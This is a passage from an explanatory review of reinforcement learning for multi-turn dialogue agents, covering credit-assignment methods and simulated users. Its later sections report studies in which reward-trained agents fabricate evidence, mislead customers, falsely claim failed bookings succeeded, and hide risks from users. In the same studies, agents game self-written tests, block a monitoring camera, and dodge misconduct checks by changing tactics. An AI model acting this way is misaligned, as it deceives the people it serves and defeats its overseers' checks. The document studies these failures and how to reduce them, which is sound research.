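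This is strong evidence that information about the other party can make up for a sparse final reward. The comparison with GRPO is lopsided because GRPO had to learn from a single yes or no. In a further test, the trained agents did better with all six simulators, by about 14 to 16 percentage points on average, but every merchant and courier in these results was a language model.

### The next reply as evidence

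Zhao and colleagues use less of the simulator's hidden information. Their starting point is that a customer's reply often shows whether the agent's last utterance worked. Each time the simulated user replies, it also outputs a private label for what it is doing:

- +1 for confirming something, finishing the conversation or supplying a fact the agent asked for
- 0 for a vague reply
- −1 for asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing its mind

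The label applies to everything the agent wrote or did since the user's previous message, including its use of tools. The method compares the labels at the same turn number across a group of conversations, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then adds half of the result to the usual GRPO advantage:

$$A_{\text{turn}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{reply}}.$$

For the first utterances of the four travel conversations, the results would be:

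| Conversation | First utterance | Label of the reply | GRPO credit | New credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | question | +1 | +1 | +1.45 |
| B | hiking trip | −1 | −1 | −1.75 |
| C | question | +1 | −1 | −0.55 |
| D | weather | 0 | +1 | +0.85 |

The question in C is still discouraged and the remark in D still reinforced, but both less than before. On average, the question is now clearly reinforced, so it should take fewer conversations to learn that it works. The labels would have separated the utterances even if all the conversations had failed.

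In tests on nine sets of customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family, the method raised average success from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages of three training runs, and the method did better in every matched pair. Most of the gain came from the two sets of telephone-support tasks, where the larger model's success rose from 26% to 84% and from 51% to 83%. Average success on the other seven sets rose by 0.4 points for the larger model and 2.7 points for the smaller one.

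Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what the user can see. In the telephone-support tasks, users change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their replies show whether the instruction worked. When an airline agent changes a booking in a database, the customer may confirm a mistake without realizing it.

The content of the labels seems to matter. In a single set of runs with the smaller model, the method averaged 39.4%, compared with 34.7% for outcomes alone. Attaching each label to the wrong turn gave 33.9%, randomising the labels gave 32.7%, and reversing their signs gave 15.1%.

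This bonus isn't potential-based, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so it can change which policy is best. An agent could collect positive labels by asking for easy confirmations. During training, the share of positive labels rose from 70% to 83%, which could reflect better service, more requests for agreement or both. Limiting the weight to 0.5 keeps the final outcome dominant most of the time but doesn't remove the incentive to ask for easy confirmations.

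### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on whole conversations | several conversations from the same start, with mixed results | gives every utterance the same credit |
| Regression on returns | finished conversations and their rewards | undervalues utterances that past agents followed up badly |
| ILQL | stored conversations that contain good moves | errors spread backwards through its own estimates |
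| ArCHer | new conversations and an accurate critic | the policy can exploit the critic's mistakes |
| REFUEL | a partner who can restart from the same point | needs many pairs of complete continuations |
| Curiosity reward | the user's true type during training | a badly designed bonus rewards long or manipulative conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | hidden concerns and willingness scores | depends on the simulator's rules for what counts as progress |
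| Zhao and colleagues' method | a label for every reply | helps little if the user can't tell whether the agent succeeded |

A company that has only recordings of past calls can use regression or ILQL, and regression is the sensible first choice because it has had better results on dialogue. With a simulator, the company can also restart conversations, which gives the cleanest comparison between two utterances but takes the most computation per comparison. ArCHer makes better use of a limited number of new conversations, as long as the company can keep collecting them and the critic stays accurate.

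Most of these methods need some successes to learn from. If no stored or simulated customer ever books a trip, every return is zero, and neither regression nor bootstrapping can distinguish a good question from a bad one. The willingness scores don't help either, because they only adjust a GRPO advantage that is zero. Imitating an informed copy, rewarding knowledge of the user and labelling replies can all give useful feedback without any successes, but they rely on the designer's idea of progress. Conversations with real customers also don't include a list of the customer's concerns or a label on each message. A developer could have a model guess these from transcripts, but any systematic error in the guesses would train the agent to do the wrong thing.

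## Where the replies come from during training

To train on single responses, a developer needs a stored prompt, a model that writes several answers and a way to score them. But a conversation stops after the agent's first utterance unless somebody replies. In the decision process, whoever replies determines the transition probabilities $P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The value of every utterance depends on those probabilities, so an agent learns what works on the partner it trains with.

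Small errors in the replies add up. Suppose the training partner's replies differ from a real customer's with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, if we pair the two as closely as possible. A conversation with $n$ replies then stays the same in both worlds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the final reward is between 0 and 1, the value of a policy $\pi$ in training, $\hat V^\pi$, and its real value satisfy

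$$|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five replies, the error could be as large as 0.41 in the worst case. Training tends to push towards that worst case because it searches for utterances that the partner rewards, including some where the partner is wrong.

The replies can come from four places.

| Source | Cost | Replies to unusual utterances | Error it introduces |
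|---|---|---|---|
| Live users | highest, in money and in people's patience | genuine, but few of them | paid volunteers may not behave like customers |
| Stored conversations | low once recorded | none, if nobody said anything similar | the replies answer a different agent |
| Simulated users | computing time, and human data if the simulator learns from people | always available, but least reliable here | the agent adapts to the simulator's habits |
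| Copies of the agent | computing time | always available | the partner talks and thinks like the agent |

NJFun had so few states that it could learn from a few dozen human callers, but language models need far more conversations. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on booking tasks for 120 steps of 64 conversations each, or 7,680 in total. With human users, people would have had to talk to a half-trained agent early on, and eight conversations at a time would have had to start from exactly the same request. Developers therefore mostly save live users for the final test.

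### Saying what nobody in the data said

A stored transcript contains the customer's replies to one particular agent. Suppose that agent asked about the budget and the customer answered "2,000 euros". At the same point, the new agent asks whether the customer has trouble walking. The transcript has no answer to that question, and pasting in "2,000 euros" would make the conversation incoherent.

The mismatch grows with each turn. If 80% of the new agent's utterances have a close enough counterpart in the data, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of its five-utterance conversations have one for every utterance. The mismatch also grows as the agent improves, since training is meant to make it say different things.

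Training only the next response avoids the problem but ignores later turns. Regression and ILQL have no data to correct a bad estimate for an utterance that nobody said. One can also fit a model of the customer to the data and let the new agent talk to it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) did this with the users' side of 268,636 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI models. Its 14-billion-parameter simulator reads the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wants, then predicts either the user's next message or that the user will leave.

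This moves the mismatch into the simulator. The people in its training data were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so its reply to something neither model would have said is a guess. Suh and colleagues warn that an agent in training may steer conversations toward such messages and exploit the unrealistic replies. They suggest starting from a real partial transcript and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an agent that sees only one or two turns ahead may never learn to ask a question that helps on the fourth. Retraining the simulator on new human conversations after each release would also help, but it would bring back the cost of live users.

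### How a simulator's flaws become the agent's habits

Most simulated users are general language models instructed to play a customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well this works on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

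The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. Simulators also seldom complained when something went wrong.

An agent that trains with such a partner learns the wrong lessons. In the earlier beach example, where replies were 90% reliable and the discount factor was 0.9, recommending the beach immediately was worth 0.60 and asking first was worth 0.81.

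Suppose the simulated customer volunteers the preference in the opening message, with the same 90% reliability. Recommending the named trip at once is now worth 0.90. Asking again is worth only 0.81 if it brings no new information, so the agent learns not to ask. When a real customer opens with just "a week away in October", the agent is in a state it never met in training. If it recommends the beach without asking, it gets 0.60, when asking first would have earned 0.81. This is why Hong, Levine and Dragan had their imagined customers hold back their preferences.

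If the simulated customer waits to be asked but always answers clearly and correctly, asking is worth 0.90 in training. If real answers are only 60% reliable, an agent that asks and follows the answer gets $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, less than the 0.60 from recommending the beach immediately. The agent also hasn't been trained to notice or check ambiguous answers.

Simulated customers who give in too easily distort training for sales conversations in the same way. Suppose real customers accept 20% of the time under pressure and 50% of the time if the agent first spends a turn addressing their worry. With the discount for the extra turn, the expected reward is 0.20 for pressure and 0.45 for addressing the worry first. If simulated customers accept 60% of the time under pressure and otherwise behave like real ones, training favours pressure, and the agent's acceptance rate with real customers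 is 20% instead of 50%.

Prompted models vary widely in how easily they give in. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators on real sessions between customers and merchants' service agents in a mobile app. A session counted as a success if the customer left contact details, and real customers did so in 51.2% of the test sessions. When models played the same customers, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro left contact details 79.7% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 5.8%. Too much resistance also harms training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of conversations that all fail.

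A simulator can also leave out a requirement of its task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* that this can make the assistant appear to fail. If the final reward checks that requirement, training will penalise a good conversation.

Better instructions don't reliably fix these flaws. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers and tried them on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

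### Training with incomplete replies

If simulated customers are too clear, one remedy is to damage their replies. Bao and colleagues split each reply into sentences and replaced each sentence with the word "inaudible" with probability 0%, 20% or 40%. The simulated customer, played by gpt-oss-120b, didn't know what was missing. This method keeps the customer's goals and knowledge the same, whereas an instruction to be vague might change both.

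They trained Qwen3.5 models with GRPO on two sets of tasks: the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and ToolWOZ, which covers bookings for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. These are the success rates, in percent, for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Replies in training | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
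|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% missing | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% missing | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Every version did worse when sentences were missing from the replies, and training with missing sentences didn't reliably help. On τ²-bench, the model trained on complete replies did best even when 40% of the sentences were missing. On ToolWOZ, the other versions led by less than the 6.1-point spread between three runs of a single configuration. Mixing the three levels of missing sentences during training, or raising the level gradually, made no clear difference either.

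Warning the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask about five times as often after a damaged reply, but success changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues then took 150 partial conversations in which a needed detail seemed to have been lost and continued them in several ways. Restoring the original reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat, made at exactly the right moment, recovered 41% of that gain, but only 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every damaged reply recovered 12% of the gain. The agent's main difficulty was therefore recognising which missing detail mattered.

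Their own method, STAGPO, changes how the agent gets credit. Before each action, the agent writes a private note of what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then looks for turns in different conversations that reached the same situation $\kappa$, such as a restaurant booking with a known area and no date, and compares what followed:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \frac{G_{i,t} - \bar G_\kappa}{\sigma}.$$

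Here $A_i$ is GRPO's advantage for conversation $i$, $G_{i,t}$ is the discounted return from turn $t$, $\bar G_\kappa$ is the average return from that situation, and $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards on the task. If a customer's date was lost through bad luck, every conversation in the group has the same disadvantage, so the second term reflects only what the agent did about it.

With 40% of sentences missing in both training and testing, STAGPO raised the ToolWOZ success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 74.8% to 81.5%, and of a 2-billion-parameter model from 72.0% to 76.8%. The smaller model still reached 72.9% on incomplete replies when STAGPO had trained it only on complete ones, compared with 63.7% for GRPO. Better credit assignment therefore seems to have mattered more than training on incomplete replies. The test was still a mild version of the problem, because it marked missing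 sentences as "inaudible", while a real person who forgets to mention a date gives no sign that anything is missing.

### Simulators that learn from people

Another remedy is to train the simulator on real behaviour. TRACER does this with 8,040 customer-service sessions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored each customer message for how interested the customer seemed, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write both the messages and the scores.

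Imitation alone produced a poor customer, who left contact details in only 12% of sessions. The messages looked plausible one at a time, but the conversations ended the wrong way. So Chen and colleagues let the simulator talk to the service agent and rewarded it for reproducing the whole course of the real session. One reward required the final interest score to match. Another compared the two series of scores:

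$$R_{\text{path}} = \exp\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|T' - T|}{T}\right].$$

$T$ and $T'$ are the lengths of the real and simulated sessions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, and $D$ is the total difference between the two series of scores after stretching them to line up as well as possible. Because of the stretching, a simulated customer who warms up one message later than the real one is penalized only slightly.

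The trained simulator left its details 50.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for real customers, and its decision matched the real customer's in 79% of sessions. General models matched in 51% to 58%. People who saw a real session beside one from the trained simulator picked the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated session came from a general model, they picked the real one over 98% of the time.

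A correct average doesn't prove that the simulator reacts correctly to each tactic, and an agent in training would find any tactic that works better on the simulator than it should. Chen and colleagues partly checked this on 449 moments in which an agent used one of six kinds of strategy. Three annotators judged whether the customer's interest would fall, stay the same or rise. The simulator agreed with them in 89% of the cases where they expected a fall, 74% where they expected no change and 81% where they expected a rise. These results are encouraging, but the service agent wasn't learning to exploit the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues leave training agents with TRACER to future work.

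Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, did train agents with their simulator. They built it in three stages, at sizes of 4 and 9 billion parameters:

1. The model learned to predict users' next messages in human conversations.
2. It learned to write a private thought before each message, from a dataset in which people had explained why they sent their messages and how they felt about the answers.
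3. Reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks taught it 13 awkward behaviours found in real conversations, such as keeping a criterion hidden, gradually changing the request, or not properly answering a clarifying question. The reward depended on whether the behaviour came at a sensible moment, sounded natural and fitted the facts of the case.

The researchers then froze the 9-billion-parameter simulator and used GRPO to train agents with it as the user. For comparison, they trained other agents in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both sets of agents on eight kinds of task, three of them new, with nine simulated users that neither set had encountered.

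| Training | Mean score | Lowest and highest score across the nine users |
|---|---|---|
| With GPT-5.5 | 26.10 | 24.51 to 27.59 |
| With MIMESIS | 29.54 | 27.21 to 31.10 |
| With MIMESIS and coaching | 31.09 | 29.72 to 32.53 |

With all nine users, the agent trained with MIMESIS did better than the one trained with GPT-5.5. It led even when GPT-5.6 played the user (31.10 against 26.85), where practice with GPT-5.5 might have been an advantage. To coach the agent, another model read the simulated user's private thought and next message, then wrote a short note on how the agent's last utterance could have been better. Training more strongly reinforced the words that became more likely once the agent had seen the note. After training, the agent works without notes.

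These gains are consistent but modest, and the test involved no people. On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time with three leading models as users, against a 63.6% success rate with people. But Zhou and colleagues report the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different agents.

Learned simulators also tend to lose track of their assigned goals. Gul and colleagues counted a simulated conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the user's requirements, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as the simulator copying out its instructions, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. The best earlier simulator produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2% after training with rewards for both completeness and naturalness.

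The naturalness reward came from a small network that classified users as real or simulated. When this network stayed fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to exploit the reward by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Because a simulator can exploit its reward just as an agent can, Gul and colleagues retrained the network every 25 steps. More than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations still failed the test.

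### Agents that talk to themselves

Self-play needs no separate simulator. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one language model play every participant in a conversation, each with a different role and private goal. Each participant received its own reward at the end, and training updated the model on all the roles together.

The first test used SOTOPIA, a collection of social situations in which two people usually want different things, such as a seller and a buyer with different prices in mind. GPT-5 scored each participant on seven criteria, including whether they had achieved their goal and whether the relationship had survived. In 100 conversations with the untrained model, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than one trained with rewards for separate utterances. It improved most at seeking compromises, which the reward didn't measure directly.

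The second test was Werewolf, a party game in which a few hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers, who vote each round on whom to eliminate. Winners got a reward of 1, or less if they were eliminated early, and losers got 0. The trained model won about 72% of games as the werewolves, up from 55%.

Because one side always wins, even a terrible game produces a reward. The models began to repeat the game's instructions and mix languages, and some of these utterances got credit because their side happened to win. The researchers first trained the model on games between human experts. They also used GPT-5 to check utterances and cancel the turn-level reward for bad ones, and stopped training when too many failed the check. Without these measures, training produced little of value.

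Self-play suits games because the rules decide who wins and the opponent improves along with the agent. It is a weaker substitute for customers, because the agents could develop a private language. Two copies of a negotiating agent could come to use "a fair price" to mean $80 and agree at once, but a human seller wouldn't know that meaning. Suh and colleagues raise this risk, citing research on cooperative games in which agents that learn together can adopt conventions that fail with people. The werewolf experiment didn't test for this problem because no people played.

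### What happens with real people

Suh and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether the choice of simulator matters to people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user, and the other was the same model further trained on WildChat. Two judge models scored each whole conversation, so the reward came at the end but wasn't limited to the outcome.

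Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns. On each turn they saw responses from two assistants, chose the better one and continued from there. The first two columns of results show judges' scores out of 100 for conversations with simulated users, and the last shows how often people preferred the assistant to the untrained one.

| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With the learned user | Preferred by people |
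|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the learned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user, but people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant over the original (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). People did prefer the assistant trained with the learned user to the original (54.3% to 61.8%), and it also won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the assistant trained with the role-playing user.

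Making the role-playing user more realistic helped somewhat. On a benchmark of difficult requests from real chats, the assistant trained with the basic version beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Real opening messages raised this to 60% and varied personalities to 61%, while a simulator that learned from real users raised it to 68%. A larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, but enlarging the learned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68% to 75%. More capable models apparently don't simulate users more realistically unless they learn from real users.

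In further simulations with the learned user, the gap between the two kinds of trained assistant widened as conversations got longer. This fits the earlier bound, because each unfamiliar reply takes the conversation further from those the assistant was trained on.

The donation agent that Hong, Lin and colleagues trained also did much worse with real people than with simulated donors. But CollabLLM's training with a role-playing user did carry over to people in a study with human writers. Suh and colleagues borrowed their role-playing instructions from that work, but CollabLLM was a larger model with a different reward, and either difference could explain why its training carried over.

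## What an outcome-only reward can encourage along the way

Suppose the travel agent sells one customer a hotel by describing it accurately, and sells another the same hotel by claiming it is on the beach when it is a kilometre inland. If the reward depends only on the booking, the agent earns 1 from each conversation. The false claim carries no penalty, so training will favour whichever approach gets more bookings.

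If truthful selling succeeds 50% of the time and misleading selling 60%, misleading a customer raises the expected reward by 0.1 per conversation. With REFUEL's update and $\eta = 1$, this small advantage multiplies the odds that the agent misleads a customer by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, in each round. If the success rates stay the same, an agent that misleads 1% of its customers at the start will mislead 60% of them after 50 rounds.

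The argument assumes that deception works better than honesty, which may not be true. If customers looked at a map and left whenever they caught a false claim, the same reward would train the agent to be truthful. But deception can also earn more reward by being faster. If both approaches succeed half the time and the truthful one takes an extra turn, then with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, truthful selling is worth 0.45 and misleading selling is worth 0.5.

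A designer can try to reverse the preference with a penalty. Suppose a check detects a misleading conversation with probability $d$ and then subtracts $c$ from the reward. Truthful selling is better if

$$0.6 - dc < 0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad dc > 0.1.$$

| Share of misleading conversations the check detects | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 2% | 5 |

If the agent's only penalty for being caught is losing its reward for the sale, the detection rate $d$ has to exceed one in six, because $0.6(1-d)$ must fall below 0.5. If the check also flags truthful conversations with probability $f$, the penalty $c$ has to be larger, because the condition becomes $(d-f)c > 0.1$. With a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the penalty has to exceed 1 instead of 0.5.

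The detection rate also has to hold for the lies the agent tells after training, which may not be the ones the designer tested. Suppose the check catches most false claims about a hotel's location but only 2% of false claims that it is nearly full, and both lies persuade customers equally well. With a penalty of 1, the second lie is still worth 0.58, so training will move the agent from lying about location to lying about availability.

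### Beliefs, wants and measurements

An agent can make its goal easier to reach by changing what the customer wants, as well as by making false claims that change what the customer believes. If it has many cruises to sell and few quiet cottages, it can spend the first few turns persuading a customer who wanted a quiet holiday that such holidays are a waste of money. Everything it says about the cruise may be true, and the customer may be pleased with the booking.

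*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's ratings depend on their current state of mind. In its example, Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates them at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so its best policy is to convert him if there are more than two steps. With a single rating at the end of the conversation, the incentive is even stronger, because Bob never records the initial −100.

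Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would remove the system's reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But if he had been one from the start, the system would have a reason to keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome. They compared eight definitions of the right objective, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

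An agent can also influence the measurement without improving the result. If customers rate the conversation before the confirmation email is due, an agent that only claims to have booked the hotel may get the highest rating. Checking the hotel's records would remove this incentive. It wouldn't discourage the lie about the beach or the sales talk about cruises, because the bookings in those cases are real.

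### What trained negotiators and persuaders do

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) reported an early example of deception in *Deal or No Deal?*, which introduced the task of dividing books, hats and balls. They trained a small network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved it with reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitator. The reward was the value of the items the agent got, up to 10 points, or zero without a deal. Some versions also planned ahead by simulating how the negotiation might end after each of ten possible messages.

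In one negotiation with a person, the agent valued only the two hats. It first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books that were worthless to it. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, let the person have the rest, and scored all 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent pretended to want a worthless item so that it could later "compromise" by giving it up.

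This is mild deception, since the agent only implied that it wanted the books, and people do the same when they haggle. The tougher tactics also raised scores only against the imitator, where the version with both reinforcement learning and planning averaged 8.3 points and plain imitation averaged 5.4. Against people, it averaged 4.6 points to plain imitation's 4.7, because people agreed to a deal with it only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for plain imitation. The imitator had given in more easily than people did, a problem that *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) also raises about simulated sales conversations.

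*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, because it counts fabrications before and after training. It uses records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One model, the prosecutor, has three turns to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor may use only a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts are easy to spot. The reward is the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

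The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. With a stubborn juror, who started at a 0.10 probability of conviction, training increased the average rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. By the end, the smaller model invented evidence in nearly every trial with a stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with a neutral one. Inventing evidence probably increases the reward more when the real evidence is unlikely to persuade the juror.

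Honest methods could also work, and the reward did not distinguish them from deception or pressure. Across 8,800 conversations, logical argument had one of the strongest links with conviction, along with misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change their belief.

Training also made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications, so some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies. The reward is the same either way. A weakness of the study is that one model both played the juror and counted the fabrications.

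*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a similar pattern in bargaining between a buyer and a seller, who exchange messages and offers and each have a private limit on the price. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as one side, with its share of the available gain as the reward. When the trained side knew the other's limit, training moved the price in its favour by 35% to 47% of the gap between the two limits. A judge model rated honesty from 0 to 4, and the scores fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. In one case, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's own limit, so that buyer would have done better to make no deal.

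Untrained models had been misleading too, but it didn't get them better prices. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a seller who knew both sides' limits, against a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit, it got only 29% of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side got the smaller share with all five untrained models they tested, partly because the uninformed side made bolder opening offers. So we can't assume that deception improves the result, but an agent trained on the result can find the cases where it does.

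Commercial pressure to train agents this way is likely to be strong. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter negotiator trained on economic results captured more than twice the share of the gain that far larger general models did.

### What agents do for a good rating

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied rewards based on users' approval. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

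In one task, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the agent can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and later gave better ratings, so the agent learned to leave out the risks.

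Williams and colleagues designed these users to give exploitable feedback, so the results don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. They therefore ran a version of a therapy task in which only 2% of users would reward the agent for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The agent learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change. An average rating would also look good, because so few people are harmed.

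### The long horizon or a poor reward?

Training on preferences between single responses also produces flattery and false confidence. *Position* (2026) argues that such preferences favour agreement and validation over the user's longer-term interests. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a related effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human judgements. After training, people with three minutes to check the answers approved more of them, although the answers were hardly any more accurate. They accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41%. With a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, the figure rose from 47% to 70%.

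That experiment had no later turns, so a poor reward is enough to produce misleading behaviour. The therapy task also involved a single response, as did the product-description task in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studies misalignment in models that compete for sales, votes or attention. It found that models trained on simulated customers wrote descriptions that also sold better to real people.

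Isolating the effect of a long horizon requires keeping the reward the same and changing only the horizon. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a programming task. A model first writes tests for a program and gets a reward if they are correct. It then writes the program and gets a reward for passing them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the second reward also trained the first step, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. When each step was trained only on its own reward, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough tests.

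The same effect appeared in a small puzzle in which an agent gets a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. With a long horizon, the agent used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. A short horizon removed the reason to block the camera.

A long horizon can make some kinds of cheating worthwhile that a short one wouldn't. For example, a sales agent could get a customer to agree early on that any hotel near the airport will do, which makes the later recommendation easier to accept. But a short horizon doesn't prevent lies that work immediately. Even with $\gamma = 0$, an agent gets full credit for falsely saying "this is the last room" if the customer books in the next message.

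The direct evidence from conversations is weak. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps, but training was so unstable that they blamed the method. A better test would be to train one agent with $\gamma = 0$ and another with $\gamma$ near 1 on the same final reward, then count each agent's false statements. Jiang and colleagues trained both versions of their negotiator but didn't analyse the tactics of the myopic one, which had $\gamma = 0$.

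A long horizon makes it worthwhile for the agent to ask about the customer's knees, so it isn't harmful in itself. The larger problem is a reward that the agent can earn through misconduct, and a long horizon gives it more ways to do so.

### Penalties on the transcript

The obvious remedy is to check the transcript as well as the result. Wei and colleagues had a model look for 11 kinds of misconduct, including fabrication, threats and impersonating an authority, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind it found. After 200 training steps, the number of kinds per trial had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. The prosecutors also ended up less persuasive than with outcome-only training, which used a different prompt. The juror's average rise grew by only about a quarter, compared with about 75% and 130% under outcome-only training.

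Training the models first on honest conversations written by GPT-5.4-mini, then applying the same penalty, reduced misconduct by 72% and 61% and improved the juror's rise by 31% and 49%. Without the penalty, the honest examples helped at first, but the models soon returned to misconduct as training continued. Teaching the models to detect fabrications brought their detection accuracy close to perfect but barely changed their behaviour.

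Fabrication and other distortions were harder to remove than coercion. This may be partly because the penalty depends only on whether a kind of misconduct appears at all. Six invented facts reduce the reward by 0.3, the same as one, so the penalty does not discourage a model from inventing more after the first.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead penalise the effect on the listener. If $\phi$ lists the true facts as zeros and ones, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the agent's $n$ utterances, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the differences, then

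$$R_{\text{misalignment}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\|\phi - b_n\|_1 - \|\phi - b_0\|_1\Big).$$

Suppose a house has no garage and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance it has one. If the seller's hints raise this to 90% over four utterances, the measure increases by 0.1. The measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deception, higher than the 0.58 to 0.74 of the four alternatives. But it does not increase when a seller lets the buyer keep a false belief, and true statements about other features can cancel out the increase from the lie about the garage.

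Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to persuade buyers to view a house. Training against deception lowered its deception score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, a fall of 78%. The task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The training itself, rather than the reduction in deception, may have caused this loss, because a model trained only for the task reward also scored 0.40. That model's deception score was 0.44, close to the 0.42 of the model before training, but it hadn't learned to sell better, so this doesn't show that successful sales training is harmless.

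Neither penalty directly discourages useful questions, because a sincere question contains no false claim. But an agent can also use questions to get past a check. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking agent stopped lying about the booking and learned to discourage the trip instead. Asking whether the user really wants to travel in bad weather looks considerate to a judge that misses the failed booking.

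### Hard limits on what the agent can say

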